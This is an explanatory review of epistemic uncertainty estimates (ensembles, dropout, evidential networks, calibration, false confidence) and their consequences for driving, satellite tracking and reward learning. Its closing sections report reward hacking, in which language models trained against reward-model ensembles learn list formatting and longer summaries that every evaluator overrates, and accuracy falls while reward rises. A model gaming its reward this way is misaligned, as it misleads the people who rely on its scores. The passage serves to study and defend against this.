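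The experiment used ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the training ten times. The mutual information computed from the ensemble was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. The true mutual information stayed at 0.368, because more training steps provided no information about J in a new task. The early value came from differences in the networks' starting weights, so it didn't partly capture the true value either.

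Young proves that the same collapse occurs whenever the best prediction is unique and training brings every copy close to it. To represent the uncertainty correctly, half the copies would have to predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1. But each would do worse on its training objective than a copy predicting 0.5, so good training removes the spread that would make the ensemble a correct measure of uncertainty.

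The total uncertainty was still correct. A prediction of 1/2 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is correct for someone who doesn't know J. But the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was wrong, because all of it is counted as aleatoric when every member of the ensemble predicts 1/2. This error wouldn't hurt someone betting on a single label at X = 1, but it would lead someone deciding whether to collect a label there to conclude wrongly that there was nothing to learn.

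This result also doesn't describe an ordinary ensemble trained on one data set. If copies of the network trained on a single task with examples only from X = 0, nothing would push their predictions at X = 1 toward 1/2, and their disagreement there would depend on initialization and the network's design. Young's two results cover opposite extremes, and most practical ensembles probably lie between them.

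The two-coin test suggests that the networks could recover the missing information by learning to predict two labels at X = 1 together. The best joint prediction would give a probability of 0.41 to both labels being 1, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance of the labels, which is the predictive variability. All the networks could agree on this joint prediction and still represent the uncertainty correctly.

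Young also proposes a test of whether data from the current source can identify J. If they cannot, Young's epistemic term for J never falls on average as the data grow, so a clear fall shows that they can. The test compared the term's average at 2 and 24 training points, using 8,000 simulated data sets for each size, and counted a fall of more than 0.021 nats as clear. It found a clear fall in all ten runs on an identifiable problem, with an average fall of 0.036 nats, and in none of the ten runs on an unidentifiable problem. The test requires the exact epistemic term, which was available because the candidate processes were known. Ensemble disagreement can't replace this term, because disagreement can fall for reasons unrelated to learning about J.

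### Dropout and evidential networks

Other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by training only one network, but their estimates have similar problems. In 2016 Osband argued that the spread from dropout need not shrink as the amount of data grows. The reason can be seen in a very simple model.

Suppose a network predicts the same number for every input, and that number is the sum of ten weights. Dropout removes each weight with probability 1/2 and doubles the ones that remain. If the training outcomes have mean ȳ and the weights, which are equal by symmetry, add up to W, the average squared error under dropout is a constant plus

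(ȳ − W)² + W²/10

The second term is the variance that dropout adds to the prediction. The error is lowest at W = 10ȳ/11, where this variance is about 0.083ȳ², regardless of the number of examples. If the outcomes average 1, the dropout variance is about 0.083 after either ten examples or ten million. With a flat prior and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior variance would fall from 0.1 after ten examples to 0.0000001 after ten million. The dropout variance also depends on the average outcome, and would be zero if that average were zero.

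In larger networks, more data can change the weights and so reduce the spread, as when Kendall and Gal's dropout variance fell by a factor of 2.8. People can also adjust the dropout rate as the data grow. But neither the method nor its formula guarantees that the spread falls at the right rate. In Jiménez and colleagues' simulations, the dropout estimate barely fell between 100 and 500 data points, while the full variance across networks fell by about two thirds.

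*Evidential networks* try to learn their own uncertainty. In the version that Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, the network outputs four numbers for each input: a predicted mean, two numbers α and β that describe the noise variance, and a number ν that acts as a count of imaginary observations. (This α is unrelated to the initialization scale.) The estimates are

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

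epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic estimate automatically shrinks as ν grows, but training has to make ν match the real amount of evidence. Maximizing the likelihood of single outcomes can't ensure this, because the likelihood depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, for example, a network that outputs β = 1 and ν = 1 would give every possible outcome the same probability as one that outputs β = 1.8 and ν = 9. But the aleatoric and epistemic variances would both be 1 for the first network, and 1.8 and 0.2 for the second. The split can't be identified from single outcomes, just as the two drugs' separate effects couldn't be identified from patients who took both.

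To choose between such settings, Amini and colleagues add a penalty for assigning high evidence to wrong predictions. The reported epistemic uncertainty depends on the strength of this penalty, much as ensemble disagreement depends on the initialization scale.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved more generally in 2022 that minimizing a loss on observed outcomes does not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Suppose that half of a coin's flips land heads and a network has to output a whole distribution for θ. If the loss scores only the average probability of heads, every distribution centred on 1/2 has the same loss of 0.693 nats. If the loss is instead averaged over the distribution, narrower distributions centred on 1/2 have a lower loss. The loss is 0.746 for the posterior after four heads and four tails, and 0.694 for the posterior after 499 of each.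 A network trained this way would minimize its loss by putting all its probability on a single value of θ, however few flips it was trained on.

In the same simulations by Jiménez and colleagues, the network that learns to output its own epistemic uncertainty gave a higher estimate after 500 data points than after 100, although the full variance had fallen.

### Disagreement in larger models

Ensemble disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks of various widths on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and repeated the experiment with dropout.

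On MNIST, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was unexpectedly low for large networks trained on little data, which is the "hole" in the paper's title. An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 image classifiers had a similar problem. Its average epistemic uncertainty rose as training images were added, up to about a thousand, and then fell.

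If trained networks disagree less as they get wider, that is not necessarily an error. Fellaji and Pennerath expected larger networks to be more uncertain because they can fit the same data in more ways, but many of those ways may compute the same function, as in Rügamer's experiments.

The rise with more data is harder to defend. If the prior is right and updating is exact, learning from another example cannot, on average, increase the mutual information between the outcome and all the weights. The networks in the width experiments trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so those with fewer images took fewer training steps. One possible explanation for the rise is that this left their predictions close to their initial values. Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause for later work.

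*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble by averaging many internal parts. Averaging hides disagreement. If the predictions of single networks have variance v, the averages of separate groups of M networks have variance v/M. The paper demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, arranging them first as 24 single members and finally as two groups of 12. The overall prediction was the same in every arrangement because it always averaged the same 24 networks. But the mutual information computed between groups shrank as the groups grew, since

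disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

and the calculation ignored the last term.

The paper tested whether something similar happens inside one network by searching a very wide network trained on MNIST for ten smaller networks, each obtained by switching off a different set of weights. Together, the ten recovered most of the mutual information of an ensemble trained separately. This is consistent with the explanation, but the search looked for networks that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Results for large pretrained image models were mixed.

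The paper also mentions a theory of infinitely wide networks, though it calls the connection speculative. In that theory, according to the paper, copies from different random starts all converge to the same function. Width alone can't guarantee this, because in Young's linear model the starting noise remains in the predictions however many weights there are, unless α or the untouched part of the query shrinks.

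### Can disagreement rank inputs correctly?

An uncertainty estimate of the wrong size may still be useful if it is higher for riskier inputs. A hospital that has a specialist check the 5% of cases with the highest uncertainty only needs the estimates to rank cases correctly. Young's interpolation result gives some support for this use, because disagreement in that setting is (α/τ)² times the true predictive variability at every query. The ensemble therefore ranks all queries correctly even when it understates every variance by a factor of 100.

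The order is correct because the prior variance is the same for every weight. Suppose instead that two features are missing from the training data, and that the prior variance is 1 for the first feature's weight and 100 for the second's. With α = 0.1 for both, a query with 2 units of the first feature has a disagreement of 0.04 and a predictive variability of 4. A query with 1 unit of the second has a disagreement of 0.01 and a predictive variability of 100, so ranking the queries by disagreement puts the less certain one lower.

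A common test mixes images from the training source with images from an unrelated one and checks whether the unrelated images have higher epistemic uncertainty. The score is the probability that a random unrelated image has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MNIST, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* found that this score improved slightly as networks became wider, even though the networks disagreed less on both kinds of image.

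Results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. Grouping the 24 networks gradually lowered the score, by enough to erase the advantage over simpler methods, according to the paper. Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data. For large networks with little data and small networks with a lot of data, it scored below 0.5, so choosing cases for review at random would have worked better than choosing them by disagreement. The networks in those two groups tended to disagree less about house-number photographs, which they had never trained on, than about the kinds of image in their training data.

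Whether disagreement ranks images usefully depends on the network and the data, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Ranking unrelated images is also only a proxy for ranking risk, because an unfamiliar image can be easier to classify than a familiar one.

### Language models and questions with several answers

Recent tests on language models show that the ranking can depend heavily on the type of question. Uncertainty about a question with only one correct answer must be epistemic, but when several answers are correct, even a model with little epistemic uncertainty may spread its probability among them.

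In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two datasets, of 468 and 2,553 questions, in which each question has several possible answers. They estimated how probable each answer should be by counting how often it appeared in Wikipedia with the question's key terms. For a question asking for an essential component of the fire triangle, the diagram of what a fire needs, this gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They defined a model's true epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from these estimates to the model's own answer probabilities.

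Their ensemble consisted of three different language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5), not copies of one model trained from different starts. They tested how often mutual information put two questions in the same order as the true measure, with 0.5 again equivalent to guessing. The other row shows *semantic entropy*, the entropy of a single model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning. The ranges cover the basic and instruction-following versions of the models:

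| Estimate | One correct answer | Smaller ambiguous set | Larger ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |

When there is one correct answer, high disagreement implies a large error, which helps explain the good results in the first column. The divergence in this case equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the ensemble's average prediction is spread evenly over four answers, the correct one has at most a 25% chance and the divergence is at least 1.39 nats. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so disagreement can be high only when that prediction is spread out. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee a small error, because all three models may be confident of the same wrong answer, but that should be rare if the models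 are usually right.

When a question has several correct answers, disagreement between models is no longer tied to ignorance. Suppose each of three models is certain of a different component of the fire triangle. Their mutual information is at its maximum, but their average prediction gives each component one third, which is close to the Wikipedia frequencies. Tomov and colleagues prove that the prediction alone can never show how accurate it is, because whatever probabilities a model outputs could match the true ones exactly or be far from them.

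This is strong evidence against using disagreement to find errors on ambiguous questions. It is weaker evidence against mutual information as a measure of ignorance, because the researchers used the model's actual error as its "true" uncertainty. Error and ignorance can differ even with exact Bayesian updating. For example, an observer with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of one half. If the coin is fair, that probability is correct, but the observer is still uncertain about the bias.

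The target probabilities may also be the wrong standard. A model that always answers "oxygen" is correct every time, but its divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies is very large. How often a drug appears in an encyclopedia is a doubtful guide to how often a doctor should recommend it. Tomov and colleagues found that two other text collections gave similar frequencies, and that random changes to the frequencies didn't affect the results much. These checks address errors in the counts, but not whether the counts are the right target. The models are also small compared with the most capable systems of 2026.

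*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates two kinds of ambiguity that affect uncertainty scores in opposite ways. When a clear question had several valid answers, Gemma 3's uncertainty scores rose even on correct responses, which made those responses harder to distinguish from mistakes. When the question itself was unclear, the model often answered consistently under one interpretation. Its uncertainty scores were then lower than on questions it got wrong, although the question didn't specify which interpretation the user meant. For some models, asking them to state their confidence in words was a better way to detect unclear questions.

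One alternative is to train models to make joint predictions directly. Tomov and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Johnson and colleagues and by Ahdritz and colleagues that do this. As with the two coins, the useful information is in how one answer changes the prediction for another. If a model has learned all three components of the fire triangle, being shown that someone else answered "heat" should not change its probabilities. They should change a lot if the model has not learned which of three answers is the only correct one. Learning this difference requires training questions with at least two independent answers each, and most collections of questions provide only one.

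## Consequences for safety-critical machine learning

Suppose a company trains five copies of a pedestrian-detection network on images from places where it never snows. It wants to sell its cars in a region where 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in snow. The company uses the disagreement among the copies as its measure of epistemic uncertainty, and relies on this measure to decide which images to collect, when the car should hand control to the driver, and whether it has tested the car enough to release it.

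Suppose the network detects either 99.9% or 90% of pedestrians in snow, and the engineers consider both rates equally plausible. The chance that it misses the next pedestrian in snow is then about 5%. Its record on dry roads would look the same in either case.

### Which data to collect

A million more tests on dry roads would leave the odds between the two detection rates at 1 to 1. A hundred tests in snow without a miss would move the odds to about 34,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Each miss in snow would shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100.

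The epistemic number does not show which kind of test the company needs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* argues that a single number conflates the advice to collect more data with the advice to collect different data. If the copies disagree about snowy images and the company concludes that its training set is too small, it may spend its whole budget testing on dry roads. The data-choice rule described earlier would instead rank tests by how much they reveal about snow.

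If the copies of the model in the ensemble agree about snowy images, the company may collect none. But copies with the same design and training data can agree because they extrapolate in the same way. The error is treating ensemble disagreement as predictive variability.

A company that confuses uncertainty about a network's weights with uncertainty about its predictions will collect data it doesn't need. It would keep buying dry-road images until the weights settled, long after the network's predictions on dry roads had converged. A wrong model can cause the company to stop too early, because the network's estimate of noise can include its own errors. The company may then accept missed pedestrians as unavoidable when a better model would detect them.

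### When to hand over control

Suppose the car hands control to the driver whenever disagreement among the five copies exceeds a threshold, and the engineers set the threshold so that 1% of dry-road images exceed it. This fixes the handover rate on dry roads but does not limit how many dangerous snowy images fall below the threshold. If all five copies miss a pedestrian, the car keeps driving because the copies agree.

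The type of uncertainty matters because a handover helps only if the driver can do better than the network. A driver with years of experience in snow may recognize a pedestrian that the network misses. In fog so thick that nobody could see a pedestrian, the car should slow down whoever is driving. Total uncertainty can be equally high in both situations.

Including uncertainty about the weights would make the rule for handing over control worse. Rügamer's measure of weight variance is one number for the whole network, so adding it to predictive variability raises the result by the same amount on every image. If the threshold stayed the same, the car might hand over control on every road.

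A temperature sensor or a weather report would be a more reliable trigger, because it does not depend on how the copies extrapolate. But it only protects against conditions the engineers have thought of.

### When testing is enough

If a detector has no misses in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Three million dry-road tests without a miss therefore show, with the same confidence, that the miss rate on dry roads is below about one in a million. Without assumptions linking dry roads to snow, these tests don't limit the miss rate in snow, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Since 1% of encounters happen in snow, the overall miss rate could be as high as about 1%.

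Another three million dry-road tests would barely change that limit. But 3,000 tests in snow without a miss would put the miss rate in snow below 0.1% and the overall rate below about 0.0011%, which is roughly 900 times lower. (Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

Neither low disagreement nor high accuracy on held-out images from dry roads can replace the snow tests. The snow tests also have to resemble real driving. If the company uses dummies on a closed track, 3,000 successes may not predict how well the system handles people in heavy winter coats.

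### Recognizing the cause

The right response depends on why the prediction is uncertain or wrong:

| Cause | Possible sign | Action | When the sign is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Errors on inputs like the query fall as the training set grows | Collect more from the same source | Relevant examples are so rare that errors barely change |
| Wrong source of data | The training records contain no inputs like the query, or the answer depends heavily on the prior | Collect from another source or run an experiment | The relevant difference is not in the records |
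| Wrong model | Errors form a pattern, or repeated measurements vary less than the model's noise estimate | Change the model | Nobody has outcomes near the query |
| Redundant parameters | Weights differ between training runs, but predictions agree wherever they matter | Compare functions and ignore the weights | Nobody can check every input that matters |

The hardest cases are those in which the data don't record the relevant difference. With hidden confounding, for example, a patient of a kind that usually goes untreated may look exactly like the treated patients in the records. Comparing inputs or measuring disagreement between models then can't reliably reveal the problem. Finding it requires knowing how doctors chose whom to treat, or running an experiment.

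Several causes can also occur together. The pedestrian detector's training data may lack snowy images, and its design may also prevent it from learning from them. Adding snowy images would then reveal the design problem without making the detector reliable in snow.

### Why calibration tests can pass

Engineers often check whether a system's probabilities are *calibrated* before relying on them. In a calibrated system, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A system can pass this check even when its prediction for a particular query has high epistemic uncertainty.

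Suppose a diagnostic model predicts a disease from a bright spot on a scan. At half of all hospitals, the scanner produces the spot, so no patient with a spot has the disease. At the other half, every patient with a spot has the disease. The model has no information about which kind of scanner a new hospital has, so it gives each patient with a spot a 50% chance of disease.

Across many new hospitals, half of these patients have the disease, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet at any one hospital its prediction is unhelpful for every patient, even though a single confirmed diagnosis would resolve the uncertainty. All of the model's uncertainty is epistemic, but the calibration test cannot distinguish it from the uncertainty of a coin toss.

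Recalibration does not help either, because it corrects equal outputs in the same way, such as turning every 90% into 80%. Here it would have to turn 50% into 0% at some hospitals and 100% at others, which requires knowing the scanner type.

Young's conclusion that a predictor in this position passes every calibration diagnostic holds if each test case comes from a new hospital, or if all the test cases come from the training source. It fails for a test on many patients from one new hospital, where either all or none of those with a spot would have the disease. But the doctors would already know which scanner they had after the first result from that test.

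A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every outcome. Young also cites a 1998 paper in which Foster showed that a forecaster can achieve calibration even when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

### A test for uninformative data

Young's falsification test, described earlier, addresses the question that calibration leaves open. Its null hypothesis is that data from the current source cannot identify the hidden fact J that matters at the query. A clear fall in the average epistemic term is evidence against this hypothesis.

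How large a fall counts as clear depends on m, the number of simulated data sets at each of the two sample sizes. With M candidate processes, the epistemic term for any one data set lies between 0 and log M. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its expected value, then gives a margin for each average:

t = log M × √(log(2/α) / (2m))

The test rejects the null hypothesis if the fall exceeds the sum of the two margins. The probability of rejecting it wrongly is then at most α. With two candidates, 8,000 data sets of each size and α = 0.05, each margin is 0.0105 nats, so the threshold is 0.021 nats.

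Young tried the test on an unidentifiable problem in which the two candidate processes were identical within the training range and differed only outside it. The average was unchanged to five decimal places, and the test rejected the null hypothesis in none of 10 runs. In the identifiable problem, the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 10 runs. There, functions from one candidate process were typically twice as large as those from the other everywhere, so the training data were enough to distinguish the two.

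Data can be useful even when the test fails to reject. In the noisy hidden-bit example with one informative label in 10,000, a hundred training examples lower the epistemic term by only about 0.002 nats. The test would miss this reduction, although unlimited data would remove all the epistemic uncertainty. With a hundred times as many simulated data sets, the threshold would drop to 0.0021, just low enough for the test to detect the reduction.

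The choice of sample sizes also matters. Young describes two candidates whose functions vary at different rates. At some queries the epistemic term rises up to about 12 training points and then falls, so comparing 2 points with 12 would suggest that the data do not help.

The test's main limitation is that it needs a known prior. Calculating the epistemic term exactly requires a list of the candidate processes, their probabilities and their predictions at the query. Researchers have all three when they train a network on simulated tasks. The car company would need a list of the ways snowy images might relate to dry ones, with a probability for each. Young leaves open whether a weaker test could work without a known prior.

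### When a wide spread looks safe

A spread that is too narrow is dangerous, but a wide spread can also make a dangerous situation look safe. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) studied this problem in satellite tracking.

Operators estimate how far apart two satellites will be at their closest approach. The satellites collide if the distance is less than their combined radius R. Suppose the best estimate of the distance is zero, and the position error has standard deviation S in each direction of the plane in which the satellites pass. The usual calculation gives a collision probability of

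1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

If the best estimate is a direct hit between two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, the calculated collision probability is 39% for a position error of 10 metres but only 0.005% for an error of 1,000 metres. The probability falls because a wider distribution puts less of its weight on the small region where a collision happens. Researchers call this effect *probability dilution*.

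Poor tracking data make the estimate of a satellite's path more variable, but they do not change the path or make a collision less likely. More randomness in the actual path would make a collision less likely, because a random push to a satellite on a collision course will probably make it miss.

A lower alarm threshold does not solve the problem. Balch and colleagues report that a NASA group treated encounters as high risk if the calculated probability exceeded 0.044%. They worked out how often that threshold would detect two satellites heading for a direct hit. For a combined radius of 10 metres, the results are:

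| Position error | Highest possible collision probability | Chance of a high-risk warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.5% | 91.2% |
| 200 m | 0.125% | 64.8% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0% |

Once the error exceeds about 337 metres, no tracking result can produce a warning, because the calculated collision probability is below the threshold even when the estimate is a direct hit.

The same thing could happen to the car. Suppose its path is 2 metres wide and the best estimate puts a pedestrian in the middle of it. If the position error is half a metre in clear weather, the probability that the pedestrian is in the path is 95%. If snow raises the error to 10 metres, the probability falls to 8%. A car that brakes only when this probability is at least 10% would therefore stop in clear weather but not in snow.

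### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their *false confidence theorem* applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over a continuous parameter, as most Bayesian methods do. For any confidence level and any frequency, both below 100%, there is a false statement to which the method will assign at least that much confidence at least that often.

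The proof uses a region around the true value that is small enough to receive little probability, so the false statement that the true value lies outside it receives a lot. For example, if a fair coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, the posterior from a uniform prior gives about 99.5% probability to the false statement that the probability of heads is not between 0.4999 and 0.5001. With more flips, a smaller region has the same effect.

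Even such a contrived region can matter in practice. Two satellites, for example, collide only if their separation lies in a small region around zero. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) adds that false confidence is not limited to extreme or trivial statements. Balch and colleagues advise checking case by case whether it affects any statement of practical interest.

They also conclude that the theorem favours frequentists over Bayesians, which is harder to accept. Suppose actual miss distances are spread evenly over a large area. Only 0.005% of encounters with an estimated distance of zero and an error of 1,000 metres would end in a collision, so the calculated probability is correct. If the operator believes this prior, moving the satellite is worthwhile whenever a collision would cost more than 20,000 times as much as the manoeuvre. The review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) likewise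 states the theorem for situations without prior information.

The two sides are calculating different frequencies. The Bayesian probability is the fraction of encounters with this estimate that end in a collision. The frequentist criticism is about the fraction of actual collision courses that the operator would fail to notice. With the NASA threshold and an error of 1,000 metres, the operator would notice none of them. The low probability mainly reflects how uninformative the tracking data are, so it is misleading to treat it as evidence that the satellites will miss each other.

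### Reporting a range instead of a number

Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. If each region extends four standard deviations, it contains the true position 99.9% of the time. One or both regions miss their satellite in at most 0.227% of encounters, so the rate of unnoticed collision courses cannot exceed 0.227%. The guarantee requires no prior, but it assumes that position errors are unbiased and normally distributed.

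If the data are poor and the region of possible separations includes both "collision" and "no collision", this method gives no positive support to either statement and treats both as plausible. An ordinary probability cannot do this, because lowering the probability of "collision" raises the probability of "no collision" by the same amount. According to *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), methods that produce ordinary probabilities can therefore guarantee reliability only for a limited set of statements.

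Raising an alarm whenever the regions overlap produces many false alarms. If both satellites have equal position errors that combine to 1,000 metres, the regions overlap whenever the estimated distance is less than about 5.7 kilometres. If actual miss distances are spread evenly, only about one alarm in 320,000 will be for a real collision course. With a combined error of 10 metres, it is about one in 44. Operators who have several days can therefore collect more tracking data before deciding whether to move a satellite.

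For the car, the company could report how its conclusions depend on the prior. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe learners that start with a set of priors instead of one, update each prior on the same data, and report the resulting set of predictions. The engineers might give the 90% detection rate any prior probability from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Data | Chance of missing the next pedestrian in snow |
|---|---|
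| No tests | 1.1% to 9.0% |
| A million tests on dry roads | 1.1% to 9.0% |
| 100 tests in snow without a miss | 0.1% |

The range shrinks if the data help and otherwise stays the same. A single prior with even odds would give 5% in the first two rows, and a reader could not tell that this number came entirely from the prior.

However, the range only covers the hypotheses on the list. If the network might detect just half of the pedestrians in snow, the upper limit of 9% is too low. The most cautious alternative is a bound without assumptions, like Manski's bounds on treatment effects, but before any snow tests that bound runs from 0 to 100%. If the company acted on the upper limit of that bound, it would have to keep the car off every snowy road, even if the network detects 99.9% of pedestrians there.

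Reducing the set to two numbers can bring back the original problem. One proposal that Shaker and Hüllermeier discuss uses the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric part and the difference between the highest and lowest as the epistemic part. In the noiseless hidden-bit example, suppose the prior probability that J = 1 ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The highest entropy is 1 bit and the lowest is 0.47, so the proposal classifies 0.47 bits as aleatoric even though the label is not random. The aleatoric part would be zero only if the set included a prior that assigned J = 1 a probability of 0 or 1.

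### When a system learns its objective

The same problems arise when a system has to learn what people want. Designers often describe a goal with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step the system takes, and the system learns to maximize the total. Because a good reward function is hard to write by hand, researchers often estimate one from people's behaviour or from their choices between pairs of results.

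*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data. It extends earlier work on learning from demonstrations, including Ng and Russell (2000). In an extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration by an optimal driver, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

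Suppose a car learns from drivers in a city with a camera at every junction, and none of them ever runs a red light. One reward function penalizes running red lights, and another penalizes being photographed while doing so. The two fit the drivers' behaviour equally well. In a city without cameras, a car that learned the second function would incur no penalty for running a red light.

Other ambiguities are harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds

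γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the factor, less than 1, by which rewards count for less with each step of delay. Over a long journey, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. This changes the total by the same amount whatever the system does.

Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for an application if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result there. The drivers' behaviour is sufficient for driving in the city with cameras but not in the one without them. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the application, as it does with redundant weights.

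### Reward models that share errors

Developers of language models commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is called *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as making decisions with a misspecified model, and points out that the reward model must be reliable on both the existing comparisons and the unusual answers that training leads to.

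One defence is to train an ensemble of several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the main way of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. The best-known evidence on their limits comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which used models with up to 3 billion parameters, small by current standards.

Comparisons between answers to the same question determine only the difference between the answers' rewards. One model might give two answers rewards of 2 and 1, and another might give them 7 and 6. The models agree on which answer is better and by how much, but their rewards for the first answer have a variance of 6.25. The researchers first had to prevent this kind of variance, which they did by adding a penalty that kept the rewards close to zero.

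In one experiment, researchers pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds for each task and model size, then turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models in each set had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

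Ensembles of reward models performed better than single reward models. In one summarization test, a larger reward model scored the chosen summaries above the original system's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose them, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% for ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs.

Using an ensemble of reward models did not prevent reward hacking in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so disagreement between the models could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads to answers unlike those in the reward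 models' training data, and that all the models extrapolate to these answers with similar errors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure on problems with known answers. It trained a model on school mathematics problems, using several language models to evaluate the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

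Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what disagreement can and cannot detect. Suppose each evaluator's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error shared by all the evaluators and an independent error of its own. Averaging reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged, while disagreement measures only the individual errors. For five evaluators:

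| Variance of shared error | Variance of each individual error | Error variance of the average score | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The ensemble in the second row has a tenth of the disagreement and five times the error variance.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot identify the shared error. If every evaluator gives a long answer 8 and a short one 6, the long answer may be better by 2 points, or the answers may be equally good and every evaluator may overrate the long one by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them from the same evaluators will not show which is true.

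Choosing from more answers makes the problem worse. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected amount by which the score overstates that answer's quality can grow in proportion to √(log K). If the error in the average score has a variance of 1 and tails shaped like those of a normal distribution, the upper limit on this expected overstatement rises from 2.1 points for 10 answers to 3.7 for 1,000.

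Detecting an error that all the evaluators share requires an outside measure of quality, such as human judgment or a program that checks answers exactly. If developers use only one outside measure and it is noisy, they cannot distinguish its noise from a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate language model, because two closely related language models may make the same mistakes.
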